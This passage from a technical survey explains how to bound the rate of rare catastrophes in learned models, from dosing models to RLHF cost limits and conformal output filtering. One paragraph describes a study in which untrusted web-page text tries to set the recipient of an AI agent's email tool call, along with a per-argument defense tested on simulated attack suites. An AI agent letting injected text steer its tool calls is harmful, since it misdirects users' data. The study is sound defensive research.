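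The experiments tested decision scaling on an investment portfolio of 20 assets, the design of a load-bearing column, and a mathematical benchmark with three simultaneous requirements. The limits on the probability of a violation were 1 in 1,000, 1 in 10,000 and 1 in 100,000, with 100 trials for each setting. Decision scaling needed fewer samples and less computing time than the standard scenario approach, and the reported violation frequencies were below the limits. Its solutions were slightly more cautious and had slightly worse objective values. On the third problem at the strictest limit, the standard approach failed in all 100 trials, each with a one-hour time limit, while decision scaling solved every one.

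In all three experiments, the researchers generated the data themselves and gave the method the correct value of t, so the results don't show what happens when the assumed tail is wrong. Suppose the hospital assumes a normal tail, uses s = 1.2 and collects the 700,000 cases. If the tail is really exponential, a model that only just satisfies the stricter requirement could kill 10 patients in a million instead of 1, or 47 if the tail follows the power law.

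## How can a model be trained against an event that gives no gradient?

Engineers can replace the catastrophe indicator with a smoother measure of how close each case came to catastrophe. They then train the model against that measure, adjusting its weight until the frequency of catastrophes meets the limit. The guarantees for this training are weaker than the statistical bounds above and mostly don't cover the indicator itself.

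Most modern models learn by gradient descent, which calculates how the average loss would change if each adjustable number in the model changed slightly, then moves each number a little in the direction that lowers the loss. This doesn't work on a count of deaths. Suppose a dosing model would have killed 3 of the 30,000 patients in the records. Adjusting its numbers slightly changes every dose a little, but the count stays at 3 unless some patient's dose crosses the lethal threshold. The gradient is therefore zero almost everywhere, and it doesn't exist where the count jumps. Multiplying the count by a large penalty K doesn't help, because that only multiplies the zero gradient by K.

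### Scoring near misses

The usual remedy starts with a danger score z, which changes smoothly with the dose and is above 0 exactly when the catastrophe occurs. If the records show each patient's lethal dose, z can be the number of milligrams by which the proposed dose exceeds it. A dose 1 milligram below the lethal dose then has a z of −1. If the records show only who died, someone has to construct a score first, and a poor score will misdirect the training.

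A surrogate is a function of z that stands in for the indicator during training. For any positive t, the hinge surrogate satisfies

1{z > 0} ≤ max(0, 1 + z/t)

where the left side is the indicator. If z is above 0, the right side is above 1, and otherwise it is at least 0. It starts to rise when z passes −t, so patients who came within t milligrams of death also push the doses down. Averaging both sides over patients gives

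p ≤ E[max(0, 1 + z/t)]

so a model that keeps the right side at or below alpha meets the limit. No other convex surrogate gives a tighter bound. Any convex function that stays at or above the indicator is at least 1 at z = 0 and never negative, so it can't fall below the hinge that has the same slope at that point.

To find the best t, require the right side to be at most alpha, multiply by t/alpha and rearrange:

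E[max(0, z + t)] / alpha − t ≤ 0

The left side is smallest when a share alpha of patients score above −t. The first term is then the average amount by which those patients exceed −t, and subtracting t gives their average score. The limit can therefore be confirmed with some hinge if the conditional value at risk (the average of the worst alpha share of scores) is below 0. Rockafellar and Uryasev made the formula widely known, and Nemirovski and Shapiro used it to approximate chance constraints. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis (2023), in *Strong Duality Relations in Nonconvex Risk-Constrained Learning*, suggest it as a more robust replacement for indicator constraints in learning.

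### One model under three kinds of constraint

Suppose a model gives 1% of patients 99 milligrams more than their lethal dose and everyone else 1 milligram less than theirs. Then z is 99 with probability 1% and −1 otherwise.

| Constraint | Value for this model | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Average score at most 0 | 0 | Passes |
| Catastrophe frequency at most 2% | 1% | Passes |
| Catastrophe frequency at most 0.5% | 1% | Fails |
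| Average of the worst 2% of scores at most 0 | 49 | Fails |

The worst 2% of patients are the 1% who die and an equal number who survive, so their scores average (99 − 1)/2 = 49.

The first constraint limits only the expected cost, so it doesn't limit how many patients die. Reversing the sign of every score would leave the average at 0, but the model would kill 99% of its patients.

A constraint on the conditional value at risk errs in the other direction, by rejecting a model that meets the limit. The model's death rate is well below 2%, but the best hinge bound on that rate is 100%. The model would pass if its overdoses were 1 milligram above the lethal dose instead of 99, although just as many patients would die. This sensitivity to severity might suit someone limiting the size of oil spills, but for a lethal dose it makes the model more cautious without a corresponding reduction in deaths.

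The hinge also brings back the wide range that the indicator avoids. With t at 1, it runs from 0 to 100 in this example, so Hoeffding's bound needs 10,000 times as many records to reach the same width as it does for the indicator. The hospital should therefore train on the hinge but verify the limit on the indicator. If this model killed 20 of 2,000 new patients, the exact binomial bound would put its death rate at no more than about 1.5% with 95% confidence, which is below a 2% limit.

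A sigmoid, 1/(1 + e^(−az)), stays between 0 and 1, and a larger a makes it steeper. It equals only one half at the lethal threshold, so its average can understate the death rate. It is also nearly flat for a patient far above the threshold, so that patient's death has almost no effect on training. Rahimi and colleagues warn that convex surrogates for constraints such as error rates can also produce models that break the original limit or are too cautious. The hinge keeps the model within the limit if the hinge's average over the true distribution is at most alpha, but it makes excessive caution more likely.

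### Adjusting the weight during training

Primal-dual training minimises

ordinary risk + multiplier × (catastrophe frequency − alpha)

and adjusts the multiplier as it goes. Chamon and Ribeiro give an algorithm of this kind, and Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2021), in *Constrained Learning with Non-Convex Losses*, adapt it to indicators. Each round has three steps:

1. Hold the multiplier fixed, and train the model to minimise its average ordinary loss plus the multiplier times the average surrogate.
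2. Count the deaths that this model causes in the records, using the indicator, and subtract alpha from their frequency.
3. Multiply the difference by a step size and add the result to the multiplier, or set the multiplier to zero if it would become negative.

On the first trade-off curve from the comparison with penalties, the ordinary risk is 0.10 + 0.000001/p, where p is the death rate. If the limit on p is 1 in 10,000 and the multiplier is 25, the best model kills 2 patients in 10,000, which exceeds the limit by 1 in 10,000. With a step size of 100,000, the multiplier rises by 10 to 35. The next model kills about 1.7 in 10,000, and the multiplier rises to about 42. As the multiplier keeps rising towards 100, the value at which the best model meets the limit, the death rate falls towards 1 in 10,000.

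The theory allows only much smaller steps. Chamon and colleagues guarantee a nearly optimal ordinary risk under one limit if the step size is at most twice the sampling error. If that error is 1 in 10,000 and the model exceeds the limit by 1 in 10,000, raising the multiplier from 0 to 100 would take at least 5 billion rounds. Their proof allows for a violation as large as 1, but the violation never comes close to that when deaths are rare, so a hospital could reasonably take larger steps.

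Fully retraining a network in every round also takes a lot of computation, so the experiments in both papers instead update the multiplier once per pass through the data. The convergence guarantees no longer apply, but both papers report good results.

Changes in the constraint's weight during training can affect the final model. Chamon and colleagues trained an image classifier with a ceiling on its average loss on images that an attacker had slightly altered. The constraint's weight, its multiplier, rose above 200 early in training and ended between 0 and 0.5. When they then trained the finished model only on unaltered images, it lost some robustness but remained more robust than a model trained only on unaltered images from scratch. The constraint had apparently guided the model to a better region of parameter space early on, which a fixed weight near the final value might not have done.

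The sigmoid adds an error of its own. If no score in the sample is within a distance tau of 0, then minimising with the sigmoid instead of the indicator raises the total by at most

2 × multiplier × (1 − sigmoid(tau))

With a multiplier of 100 and a sigmoid(tau) of 0.99995, the error is 0.01. On the same curve, a limit of 1 in 100,000 implies a multiplier of 10,000, which raises the error to 1, the entire range of the ordinary loss. A steeper sigmoid reduces the error, but then fewer patients are close enough to the threshold to affect training.

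### The duality gap

For any multiplier, the lowest total that training can reach is a lower bound on the ordinary risk of the best feasible model, because that model meets the limit, so the second term of its total is zero or negative. Primal-dual training looks for the multiplier that makes this bound as high as possible. The duality gap is the difference between that highest bound and the best feasible model's ordinary risk.

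The gap is large for the three models from the comparison with penalties. With a limit of 1 death in 2,000 patients, the best feasible model is B, which is exactly at the limit and has an ordinary risk of 0.19. A has an ordinary risk of 0.10 but kills 1 patient in 1,000, and C kills nobody but has an ordinary risk of 0.20. The lower bound peaks at 0.15, when the multiplier is 100, so the gap between it and B's risk is 0.04. As with a fixed penalty, training selects A when the multiplier is below 100 and C when it is above 100, but never B. The multiplier rises while A is selected, because A exceeds the limit, and falls while C is selected. Training therefore alternates between the two, and the hospital gets whichever model is current when training stops.

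A richer class of models can close the gap. Suppose a model gives A's dose to patients whose weight in grams is an even number and C's dose to the rest. This model has no randomness, but its ordinary risk is 0.15 and its death rate is 1 in 2,000, the same as if it flipped a coin. A class is decomposable if it contains every model made by splicing two of its members this way. The gap is zero for such a class, even with losses that aren't convex, provided that some model is strictly inside the limit and no single patient description has positive probability. Kalogerias and Pougkakiotis prove this for averages and for conditional value at risk, and also address technical problems in the earlier proof by Chamon and colleagues. Their result covers discontinuous losses, including the catastrophe indicator. But the theorem assumes known distributions, and a decomposable class is generally far too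 rich to learn from data.

A neural network can only approximate such a class. Chamon, Paternain and colleagues (2020), in *The Empirical Duality Gap of Constrained Statistical Learning*, bounded the resulting error for convex losses. They also point out that for such models there may be no fixed penalty weights that lead to a feasible model. In Chamon and Ribeiro's version of the bound, the part of the error that remains however much data there is equals

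(1 + sum of the multipliers) × M × nu

where nu measures how closely the network can imitate any function in the larger class, and M how quickly the losses change with the model's output. Because of this leftover error, they call the method near-PACC. With a multiplier of 10,000, keeping the error to 0.01 requires M × nu to be about one in a million.

The multiplier also scales up the sampling error. If the network can imitate every function perfectly and the multiplier and VC dimension are both 100, the bound in the 2021 paper requires about 280 billion records to estimate the best feasible ordinary risk to within 0.01.

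Chamon and Ribeiro assume convex losses. The 2021 paper drops that assumption for classification but still requires losses that change continuously with the model's output, which rules out the indicator itself. Chamon and colleagues can guarantee that training approximately meets a limit on the indicator, but to guarantee that the ordinary risk is also nearly optimal, they need either smooth losses or the assumption that scores stay away from 0.

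### Why training may produce a mixture

Knowing the best achievable ordinary risk doesn't give the hospital a model. Chamon and Ribeiro conclude that the learned model approximately meets the limit, but their proof has a gap. They argue that if the model broke the limit on the sample, raising the multiplier would raise the lower bound indefinitely. That would be true if the model stayed the same, but a larger multiplier can change which model is best. In the example, raising the multiplier above 100 switches training from A to C, and the lower bound falls.

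The 2021 paper is more careful, stating that its guarantee for the last round doesn't make the last model nearly optimal or even approximately feasible. It proves both properties for a mixture, in which the hospital keeps the models from every round and picks one at random for each patient. In the example, the mixture uses A and C about half the time each. The mixture satisfies the limit to within the sampling error plus an amount that shrinks as the number of rounds grows.

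Other researchers build the mixture in from the start. According to Chamon and colleagues, Agarwal and co-authors optimise directly over probability distributions on models, which turns the task into a linear program with no duality gap. Cotter and co-authors use a smooth surrogate to train the model and a more complicated rule to update the weights. Chamon and colleagues say that this method achieves similar feasibility, but that its proof of near-optimality applies to the surrogate problem, not the original one.

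Rahimi and colleagues explain why these methods return mixtures. Without convexity, the best multipliers determine only an average of the constraint values of several nearly optimal models, and no single model needs to match that average. With one limit, at least one of these models meets it, though that model may be as cautious as C. With limits on two kinds of catastrophe, one model may exceed the first limit and another the second, so that only a mixture meets both.

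A mixture of dosing models is open to the same objections as the coin flip. It would also require the hospital to store and run many models.

### Adding a squared penalty

Boero, Hounie and Ribeiro (2025), in *AL-COLE*, avoid the mixture with an augmented Lagrangian, a method from the 1970s that adds a squared term to the total. Let s be the catastrophe frequency minus alpha. When the limit is broken or nearly broken, training minimises

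ordinary risk + multiplier × s + c × s²

where c is a second weight. For a model well inside the limit, the two added terms are replaced by a constant, so that extra safety earns no further credit.

In the three-model example, a multiplier of 100 and a c of 300,000 give totals of 0.225 for A, 0.190 for B and 0.192 for C. Training now selects B, which no ordinary penalty could make it do. But c has to be very large because s is so small, and squaring s makes it smaller still. Rahimi and colleagues object that tuning c can make the optimisation numerically unstable.

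Boero and colleagues prove that the duality gap disappears and that the learned model's ordinary risk approaches the best feasible value as data accumulate. The last model is then good enough to use alone. They assume that the losses have second derivatives, that the best model satisfies two further technical conditions, and that training finds nearly the lowest possible total each time. The catastrophe indicator is not smooth enough to meet the first assumption. Replacing it with a sigmoid fixes this, but the theorem then bounds the sigmoid's average value instead of the death rate.

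In August 2026, Rahimi and colleagues showed that the ordinary Lagrangian can also work without a fixed approximation error. They use kernel models, which predict from a weighted measure of similarity to known cases, and let the models become more complex as the sample grows. The full class can approximate a decomposable one as closely as desired, but the models used at each sample size are simple enough to learn from the data. They prove that the best achievable ordinary risk can be learned to any accuracy, though the learned model itself may still miss that risk or the limit by up to an amount they call the closure-realization gap.

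This gap measures how far the averages that the multipliers determine can be from what the optimal models in the class achieve. It is zero when the lower bound has a smooth peak. In the three-model example, the lower bound has a sharp corner at 100, where training switches between A and C.

The result requires a model strictly inside the limit, losses that change continuously, and a condition on how the learned models behave as the sample grows. Rahimi and colleagues also prove that, even without constraints, no single sample size works for every distribution when the class is this rich, so the hospital can't use the theorem to decide in advance how many records to collect.

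### What the experiments tested

Chamon and Ribeiro trained a small network on the Adult dataset to predict whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. Without a constraint, about 8% of its test predictions would have changed if the person's gender had been reversed. They then limited the difference between the predicted probability distributions for the original and reversed gender, measured by the Kullback–Leibler divergence. Reversing gender changed 0.1% of predictions when they limited each person's divergence and 0.2% when they limited the average.

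The individual limits also showed where the constraint was hard to meet. About 96% of the multipliers ended at zero. The people with the largest multipliers were more often married, non-white or born outside the United States than the rest of the sample.

The experiment closest to a catastrophe limit predicted which criminal defendants in the COMPAS dataset would reoffend. Chamon and colleagues required that the share of people predicted to reoffend in each racial group be at most 1 percentage point above the overall share. They trained with a sigmoid of steepness 8. Without the constraint, the classifier predicted reoffending for 52.2% of African-American defendants and 38.4% of all defendants, a gap of 13.8 points. With the constraint, the overall share was 38.9% and accuracy was almost unchanged, but the gap on the test data was 1.5 points, still above the limit.

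Boero and colleagues used the same dataset to compare ordinary and augmented Lagrangians, again with limits on divergence. They report that reversing a defendant's gender changed 1.5% of predictions, down from 7.6%. A mixture of models from ordinary primal-dual training did about as well as the single model from the augmented method, whose multipliers oscillated less during training.

None of these experiments limited the frequency of an event rarer than about 1%. The 0.1% on the Adult data is a rare outcome, but the constraint that produced it applied to a continuous divergence estimated from everyone in the data. The COMPAS constraint applied to frequencies, but these were near 40%.

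A limit of 1 in 10,000 would be a much harder test. Chamon and colleagues trained on batches of 128 cases, and if deaths occurred at that rate, only about 1 batch in 79 would contain one. In 30,000 records, the limit allows 3 deaths, and the conditional value at risk depends on the scores of only the 3 patients in the most danger. A flexible network could learn to protect those 3 without becoming safer for similar patients outside the records.

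## What does a separate safety test certify?

A safety test on fresh records can certify that a finished model meets the limit on deaths, no matter how the hospital trained it or how many other models it could have chosen. The test doesn't show that the model's ordinary risk is close to the lowest possible. Many models that meet the limit will also fail the test.

### Why fresh records help

Suppose the hospital divides its records at random, trains the model on one part, and leaves the other part unused until the model is final. A flexible network can fit its training records by luck, but it can't have adapted to the unused ones. The zero-event bound therefore applies as it would to a model fixed in advance, and the hospital no longer needs the far larger samples that the uniform bounds required to cover every model in the class.

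The locked records can't be used for training. Suppose the limit is 1 in 1,000, as it will be from here on, and the hospital has 4,000 records. A test at 95% confidence uses 2,995 of them and leaves about 1,000 for training. If the hospital retrains on all 4,000 after the model passes, the result will be a different model, which the certificate won't cover.

### How often a safe model fails

As shown earlier, a model at half the limit has only a 22% chance of passing a test that allows no deaths. The hospital can raise that chance by running a larger test and allowing some deaths. It picks the number of cases so that a model exactly at the limit would pass at most 5% of the time.

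| Deaths allowed | Cases needed | Chance of passing at half the limit | Chance of passing at a tenth of the limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 3,000 | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 4,700 | 31% | 92% |
| 5 | 10,500 | 57% | over 99% |
| 10 | 17,000 | 77% | over 99% |
| 17 | 25,500 | 90% | over 99% |

The hospital has to choose a row before it opens the records. If it picks a row that its model passes after seeing the results, the confidence error rises above 5%.

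A model whose death rate is close to the limit needs a large test to certify it. At 80% of the limit, the test needs about 193,000 cases for the model to have a 90% chance of passing. If records are scarce, it may be easier to make the model more cautious than to enlarge the test.

The test is much better at catching models far over the limit than models slightly over it. With no deaths allowed, a model at twice the limit passes about 1 time in 400, and a model at ten times the limit passes about 1 time in 12 trillion. So if the test certifies an unsafe model, that model is unlikely to be far over the limit.

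However, many of the certificates that hospitals issue can be false. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each test one model. In 900 of them the death rate is just above the limit, and in the other 100 it is half the limit. About 45 of the infeasible models pass, along with 22 of the feasible ones, so two-thirds of the certificates are false. The test passes only 5% of the infeasible models, as guaranteed, but the share of certificates that are false also depends on how good the models were before testing.

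### Testing several models

A hospital whose model fails will probably build another one and test that. If it tests ten models that are each just above the limit, each on fresh records, there is a 40% chance that at least one passes. To keep the overall confidence error at 5%, it can give each test a tenth of delta, which raises the number of clean cases each test requires from 2,995 to about 5,300. The larger number comes from the formula for a finite list of models, ln(M/delta)/alpha, except that M counts only the models the hospital tests, not the millions that training could have produced.

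With this correction, the hospital can use the same test records for all ten models, provided that the engineers learn only that each one failed. Until a model passes, the engineers hear the same thing whatever the records contain, so the next model is still independent of the records. If they see which patients died, they can repair the model for those particular patients, which amounts to training on the test records.

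### Seldonian algorithms

In 2017, Thomas and colleagues proposed making the safety test part of the learning algorithm. They called such algorithms Seldonian, after Hari Seldon in Isaac Asimov's *Foundation* novels. *Preventing undesirable behavior of intelligent machines* (Thomas, da Silva and colleagues, 2019), a later version of the work, describes the usual design.

The algorithm splits the data in two. It uses the first part to choose a candidate that performs well and looks likely to pass the safety test. A candidate with a death rate right at the limit would nearly always fail, so the algorithm looks for one with some margin. It then uses the second part to compute an upper bound on the candidate's undesirable behaviour. If the bound is within the limit, the algorithm returns the candidate. Otherwise it returns "no solution found".

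This answer counts as safe in the theory because the algorithm has not put a new model into use. But the hospital then continues as before, and its doctors, working without a model, may already be killing more than 1 patient in 1,000.

The bound in the test has to suit the event. Thomas and colleagues call an algorithm quasi-Seldonian if it relies on reasonable but false assumptions, such as treating a sample average as normally distributed, as Student's t-test does. Like the two-standard-error interval described earlier, the t-test has a margin of error of zero if nobody dies. A t-test on the catastrophe indicator would therefore certify a model after two patients if both survived, which the binomial bound would not do.

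The experiments dealt with problems much more common than death. One used records of 43,303 students in Brazil to predict university grades from nine entrance exams. Three standard methods overpredicted men's grades and underpredicted women's. Thomas and colleagues required the average errors for men and women to be within 0.05 of each other, with about 95% confidence. Both their algorithms removed most of the bias.

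In another experiment, classifiers predicted whether a student's grade average would be above 3.0, under each of five definitions of fairness in turn. Across 250 trials, the Seldonian classifier never broke the limit it was given. Two existing fairness methods, Fairlearn and Fairness Constraints, each broke the limit under at least one definition.

The insulin experiment described earlier also used this design. The algorithm needed only one to five months of simulated data to improve on the starting treatment. None of its 200 trials failed, so by the zero-event bound, the chance of a failure in any one trial is at most about 1.5%, with 95% confidence.

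A synthetic example in the 2017 preprint shows why more data alone wouldn't have been enough. The task is to predict job applicants' aptitude, which mostly falls between −3 and 3, from the quality of their résumés. The line that minimises the squared error favours one group over the other by 0.67 on average, and it would still do so with unlimited data. The groups are equally large, the data contain no bias, and no other predictor, linear or not, is more accurate. Accuracy and fairness conflict in this example, so the fairness requirement has to be stated separately.

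### Two different probabilities

Thomas and colleagues write their guarantee as Pr(g ≤ 0) ≥ 1 − delta, where g measures the undesirable behaviour of the model the algorithm returns. Delta limits how often the algorithm returns an unacceptable model, not how often a given model causes harm, so any limit on the frequency of harm has to be part of g.

If the hospital sets g to p − 0.001 and delta to 0.05, the algorithm has at most a 5% chance of returning a model that kills more than 1 patient in 1,000. But g can be defined differently. In the insulin experiment, it compared the average severity of low blood sugar with the average under the starting treatment. Thomas and colleagues mention that a user could instead score each day as 1 if the undesirable event happened and 0 otherwise. The average would then be a frequency, but the guarantee would still be only that the event became no more common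 than before.

With a delta of 5%, it might seem that a certified model could put up to 5% of patients in danger. For a test that allows no deaths, the true figure is far lower. The chance that a model passes the test on 2,995 patients and then kills the next one is

(1 − p)^2,995 × p

which is at most about 1.2 in 10,000, whatever p is. Very dangerous models almost never pass, and models that usually pass almost never kill. (The figure counts a model that fails the test as harmless, because the hospital doesn't use it.)

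### Testing many settings of one model

Engineers can often adjust a model after training it, for example by changing how cautiously it sets doses. *Learn then Test* (Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues, 2021) treats the choice of a setting as a series of hypothesis tests, all using the same held-out records.

For each setting, the method tests the hypothesis that the death rate exceeds alpha. The p-value measures how unlikely so few deaths would be if that were true. With no deaths in n cases, it is (1 − alpha)^n. If the p-value is low enough, the method rejects the hypothesis and certifies the setting. It corrects for the number of settings, so with probability at least 1 − delta, all certified settings meet the limit. The hospital can therefore pick the one with the lowest ordinary loss on the same records. If no setting is certified, the method abstains.

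The simplest correction, Bonferroni's, divides delta equally among the settings. If the model has 100 settings and the hospital has 10,000 test records, each setting needs a p-value of at most 0.0005, which it gets only if it causes at most one death on those records.

Fixed sequence testing allows a setting to pass with more deaths, here up to four. The hospital orders the settings beforehand, in this case from most to least cautious, tests each one at the full 5%, and stops at the first failure. The chance of certifying any infeasible setting is still at most 5%, because the hospital can do so only if the first infeasible setting in the order passes, and that one setting passes at most 5% of the time.

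The order affects only how useful the result is. If an early setting fails by bad luck, the hospital never tests the good ones after it. Angelopoulos and colleagues suggest starting at several points in the order and dividing delta among them, or moving each setting's share of delta to its neighbours when it passes. They found that fixed sequence testing certified far more settings than Bonferroni's correction. Unlike earlier methods of this kind, theirs doesn't require the risk to rise or fall steadily as the setting changes.

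*Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)* (Tong, Feng and Li, 2016) solves a similar problem with an "umbrella algorithm" that works with nearly any classifier that gives each case a score, including neural networks. For example, a hospital may want to limit the share of cancer patients it declares healthy. It trains the scoring function on half of the cancer patients and all of the healthy people, so that people who look healthier get higher scores. It then scores the other half of the cancer patients and uses one of their scores as the cutoff above which it declares someone healthy.

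The safest choice is the highest of these scores. The true miss rate then exceeds alpha with probability at most (1 − alpha)^n, where n is the number of patients held out. With alpha and delta both at 0.05, keeping this probability at or below delta requires at least 59 patients, because 0.95^59 is just under 0.05. With 500 patients, the hospital can lower the cutoff until it misses 16 of them, or 3.2%. Fixed sequence testing with exact binomial p-values would give the same cutoff, since lowering the cutoff can only add misses. *Tensor Neyman-Pearson Classification* (Liu, Chen and colleagues, 2025) lists the algorithm with default values of 0.1 for both alpha and delta, which require only 22 cases.

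In 1,000 simulated data sets of 1,000 cases each, Tong and colleagues lowered the cutoff until the miss rate in the sample reached 5%. The true miss rate was within that limit only about half the time. Cross-validation, which averages the miss rate over several splits of the data, did no better. The umbrella algorithm kept the true miss rate within the limit at least 95% of the time.

Tong and colleagues also applied it to predicting state-led mass killings. Only 60 of the 6,365 observations preceded the start of one, and splitting these in half leaves 30 for setting the cutoff. With so few, no cutoff can guarantee a miss rate below about 7%, even at 90% confidence. They suggest that a 20% limit on the miss rate might be reasonable if political scientists want false alarms in no more than 40% of the cases without a mass killing.

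### Language models with an average limit

Developers commonly train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of responses, a reward model learns to predict which they prefer, and the language model learns to produce responses with high predicted reward. A single reward has to cover both helpfulness and harm, so a very helpful answer to a dangerous question may score well.

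Dai, Pan and colleagues (2023), in *Safe RLHF*, trained separate models for helpfulness and harm. Crowdworkers labelled a response as safe only if it posed no risk in any of 14 categories of harm. They also ranked pairs of responses separately for helpfulness and harmlessness. The reward model learned from the helpfulness rankings. The cost model learned from the harmlessness rankings and the safety labels, so it tended to score harmful responses above 0 and harmless ones below.

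Dai and colleagues wanted every response to have a cost of at most 0. Since this is hard to guarantee, they limited the average cost instead and adjusted a multiplier during training, much as in the primal-dual methods above. They added a constant to the average to control the probability of harmful responses. A larger constant makes training more cautious, but a limit on the average cost doesn't bound how often harm occurs.

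Researchers trained Alpaca-7B in three rounds. From the second round on, they attacked the model to find prompts that still produced harmful answers, and added these to the training prompts. Human evaluators judged the final model both more helpful and less harmful. However, the method has no held-out test that would give a confidence level for the limit.

Chittepu, Metevier and colleagues (2025) added such a test in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback with High-Confidence Safety Constraints*. Their method, HC-RLHF, is a Seldonian version of Safe RLHF. During training, it requires the average cost plus a margin to be within the limit. The margin grows with the standard deviation of the costs and shrinks as the test set gets larger. The trained model then answers held-out prompts, the cost model scores the answers, and a t-test gives an upper bound on the average cost. If the bound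 exceeds the limit, the algorithm returns "no solution found".

HC-RLHF guarantees with high confidence that the expected cost stays within a limit. *Safe Inference-Time Alignment via Lagrangian Reward Augmentation* (2026) describes this guarantee as replacing the limit on expected cost, but it still applies to the expected cost. The confidence level is a probability over draws of the data, and the guarantee places no limit on the share of responses that are harmful.

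The limit is also hard to interpret. Chittepu and colleagues trained their cost model only on comparisons of which response was more harmful, and left out the safety labels that Dai and colleagues had used. Adding 10 to every score would not change any comparison, so this training does not determine the score at which a response becomes harmful. The published algorithm also mistakenly compares the upper bound on the average cost with 0, which is correct only if the limit is 0.

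The main experiment on the guarantee consisted of 30 runs of the method on a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, with 1,000 training cases, a limit of 0 and a delta of 0.1. All 30 candidates passed the safety test, and all met the limit on a large held-out data set. If the runs were independent, this would put the failure rate at no more than 9.5% with 95% confidence, just below the 10% allowed. But the runs resampled the same data, so the evidence is somewhat weaker. Because every candidate was safe, the experiment also doesn't show whether the safety test would catch an unsafe one.

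In a second experiment, Chittepu and colleagues used Llama3.2-3B with 72,000 training cases and 4,000 test cases. HC-RLHF met all five limits they tried, from 0 down to −12, while Safe RLHF missed the two strictest. They ran each only once and caution that a single trial can't establish a failure rate.

Across three language models, the cost model rated 97% to 99% of HC-RLHF's responses as safe. The 1% to 3% it rated as harmful is far above any limit that would suit a catastrophe. The developers could also have bounded the frequency of harmful ratings directly. If the cost model flagged 40 of 4,000 test responses, for example, the binomial bound would put the true frequency at no more than 1.3%, with 95% confidence. If it flagged none, the bound would be about 1 in 1,300.

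According to *Safe Inference-Time Alignment*, a 2026 successor called RAD constrains the whole distribution of costs instead of the average. The strictest such constraint would require that costs above any given level be no more common than under a comparison model. This would also limit severe harm, but only relative to the comparison model.

### Filtering a language model's output

Other researchers leave the language model unchanged and control which of its outputs are used. Many use conformal prediction, which sets a threshold from a sample of earlier cases. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) notes that these methods usually filter or threshold outputs without changing the model's parameters. These methods assume that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that any order of the old and new cases is equally likely.

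Suppose a developer scores 999 responses for danger and blocks any future response that scores higher than all of them. By the same argument as for the most sensitive patient in a sample, the chance that the next response will be blocked is at most 1 in 1,000. This takes a third as many cases as the safety test, but the guarantee is weaker because it averages over all the samples the developer could have drawn. The developer has up to a 37% chance of drawing a sample for which more than 1 in 1,000 future responses will exceed the threshold.

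The guarantee such a method gives depends on what it scores. *Conformal Language Modeling via Posterior Sampling* (2026) deals with false claims. Earlier methods split a response into separate claims and removed those that looked unreliable, which can leave text of little use to the reader. The paper's method instead makes the model more likely to produce reliable responses. In both cases, the guarantee concerns how much of the output is false, and an error in a date may count as much as an error in a drug dose.

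*Beyond Aggregate Risk* (Rahman, Rahman and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for AI agents that call software tools. An email tool, for example, might take a recipient, a subject and a body as arguments. Text from an untrusted web page may reasonably influence the body but should never determine the recipient. Rahman and colleagues argue that a guarantee for the call as a whole can hide a failure in one dangerous argument among many harmless ones. If a tool had ten arguments and attackers controlled only the recipient, in 5% of calls, just 0.5% of all arguments would be compromised, but 1 email in 20 would go to the wrong person.

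Their method therefore gives each kind of argument its own threshold and risk limit, and it works with any detector that scores arguments separately. They tested it with six language models on two collections of simulated attacks, AgentDojo and InjecAgent. It stayed within the limits more consistently than the other methods they evaluated, including when the attacks adapted to it.

Each limit needs its own data. To certify a limit of 1 in 1,000 for each of four kinds of argument with the zero-event bound, at 95% confidence overall, a developer would need about 4,400 examples of each kind, with no events among them. If only 1 call in 100 includes a password, collecting 4,400 password examples would take about 440,000 calls.

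## How is catastrophe limited when decisions are made in sequence?

The hospital can treat a whole sequence of decisions as one case and check whether a catastrophe happened anywhere in it. The bounds for single decisions then apply to sequences of any length. Finding a good model is harder than for single decisions, because each decision changes the situations that follow, and learning by trial and error can cause catastrophes.

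Suppose a model controls a sedative pump in intensive care and adjusts it 1,000 times during a patient's stay. Too much sedative slows breathing, and a catastrophe occurs when the patient's oxygen falls low enough to damage the brain.

A policy is a rule that chooses an action based on the current state, and an episode is one run from start to finish. In the pump example, the policy sets the pump rate based on the patient's vital signs and drug level, and an episode is one stay. In a Markov decision process, the probabilities of the next state depend only on the current state and action. A constrained Markov decision process also assigns a cost to each step. The goal is to find a policy that earns as much reward as possible over an episode, which is the equivalent of a low ordinary loss, while keeping the expected total cost within a limit.

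Researchers often train such policies with adjustable multipliers. Montenegro, Papini and colleagues (2024) use this approach in *Last-Iterate Global Convergence of Policy Gradients for Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, but warn that expected cost may not reliably indicate safety.

### Counting steps or counting episodes

Suppose each step with dangerously low oxygen costs 1. Under one policy, 1 patient in 1,000 has a spell of low oxygen that lasts 100 steps. Under another, 1 patient in 10 has low oxygen for a single step. Both policies have an expected total cost of 0.1, but a patient is 100 times more likely to suffer a catastrophe under the second.

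Every episode with a catastrophe adds at least 1 to the count, so the expected count is at least the probability of one or more catastrophes. Limiting the expected count to 0.001 therefore limits the probability to 0.001 too, but this can be far too strict when dangerous steps cluster. The policy with long spells meets the 0.001 limit on probability, yet its expected count is 100 times that limit.

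The standard remedy is to add a flag to the state. The flag starts at 0 and changes to 1 the first time a catastrophe occurs. The step on which it changes has a cost of 1, and every other step has a cost of 0. The total cost of an episode is then 1 if it contains a catastrophe and 0 otherwise, so the expected total cost equals the probability of a catastrophe.

*Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning Applied to Control under Constraints* (Geibel and Wysotzki, 2005) uses a version of this device. An episode ends when the process enters an "error state", such as an overflowing tank. The process then moves to an extra state, at a cost of 1, and stays there.

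The flag keeps the range of the total cost at 1, however long the episode is. A count over 1,000 steps has a range of 1,000, so Hoeffding's bound would need a million times as many episodes to reach the same width. With the flag, the hospital can also use the zero-event bound, counting each stay as one case. Both bounds require the stays to be independent, but steps within a stay can depend on one another.

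Discounting understates the risk of catastrophe, as Geibel and Wysotzki note. Many methods multiply each cost by a factor such as 0.99 for every step that passes before it, which makes long sequences easier to analyse. With that factor, a catastrophe at step 500 would count for only 0.0066 of its full cost.

The flag also gives a policy no reason to prevent a second catastrophe. In their tank experiment, Geibel and Wysotzki assume that the controller can ignore the tank's limits for the rest of the episode once they have been broken. A hospital would want its pump to keep avoiding harm after a patient's first injury, so it would need a separate cost for further harm.

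### Dividing the limit among the steps

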